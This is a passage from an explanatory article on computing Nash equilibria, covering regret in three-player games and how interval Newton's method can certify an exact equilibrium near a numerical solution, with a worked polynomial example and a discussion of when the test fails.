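For the friends who alternated between restaurants, this gives (1/2 − 3/4) + (3/4 − 3/8) = 1/8, as before. With three players we need another term, because averaging also removes any coordination between a player's two opponents. For example, the opponents might both choose an action in half of the rounds and both avoid it in the rest. Independent players with the same averages would both choose it in only a quarter of the rounds.

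A final profile written in decimals consists of rational numbers, so we can calculate its regret exactly, whatever method produced the profile. Fearnley and colleagues checked all their results this way. Li and Huang computed their bounds in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which is accurate enough to choose between profiles but does not strictly prove the bounds.

### Certifying a nearby exact equilibrium

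Low regret does not show that an exact equilibrium is nearby, but a separate calculation sometimes can. It works with intervals instead of single numbers, so that rounding errors cannot affect the conclusion:

1. Take the supports from the numerical answer and write the indifference conditions as a system with as many equations as unknowns.
2. Draw a small box around the answer and apply Newton's method to the whole box. If the result lies inside the box, the box contains exactly one solution.
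3. Check that everywhere in the box, the actions in use have positive probabilities and every unused action earns less than those in use.

If all three steps succeed, the solution in the box is an exact equilibrium. In Orzech and Rinard's three-player game, the third player's probability solves f(x) = x² + 3x − 1 = 0. Suppose that a solver returns 0.3028, and we take the interval from 0.30 to 0.31. There f(0.3028) = 0.00008784, and the slope 2x + 3 is between 3.60 and 3.62 throughout the interval. Newton's method subtracts the first number divided by the second, which gives

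0.3028 − 0.00008784/[3.60, 3.62] ⊂ [0.3027755, 0.3027758].

The new interval lies inside the old one, so it contains exactly one root. This root determines the other two probabilities, which are also strictly between 0 and 1. Every action is in use, so there are no unused actions to check, and we have located an exact equilibrium to six decimal places. Such methods can also prove that a region contains no solution, as the article *interval Newton* explains.

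*Certifying zeros of polynomial systems using interval arithmetic* (2020) describes software that does this automatically for systems of polynomial equations. For a typical game with three players and three actions each, a fully mixed equilibrium must satisfy six equations in six unknowns. *Solving polynomial systems via homotopy continuation and monodromy* (2016) finds ten solutions to such a system and certifies them with related software. Solutions with complex or negative values are not equilibria, so step 3 is still necessary. In *Finding All Nash Equilibria of a Finite Game Using Polynomial Algebra*, Datta warns that interval methods require much more computation as the number of unknowns grows, since a box in D dimensions has 2<sup>D</sup> corners.

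The test requires an isolated solution at which the equations are not flat. The branching process described earlier fails because its equation, x = 1/2 + x²/2, is equivalent to (x − 1)² = 0. The left side has zero slope at the solution, so Newton's method would have to divide by an interval containing zero. A game can fail the test in the same way, or because it has a continuum of equilibria or an unused action that earns exactly as much as the actions in use.

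Even when the conditions hold, the test may need more precision than is practical. In the three-player games that encode PosSLP, one action's advantage over another can be so small that the intervals might need exponentially many digits to show which is better. A failed test is inconclusive, and the calculated regret is then all we know about the answer.
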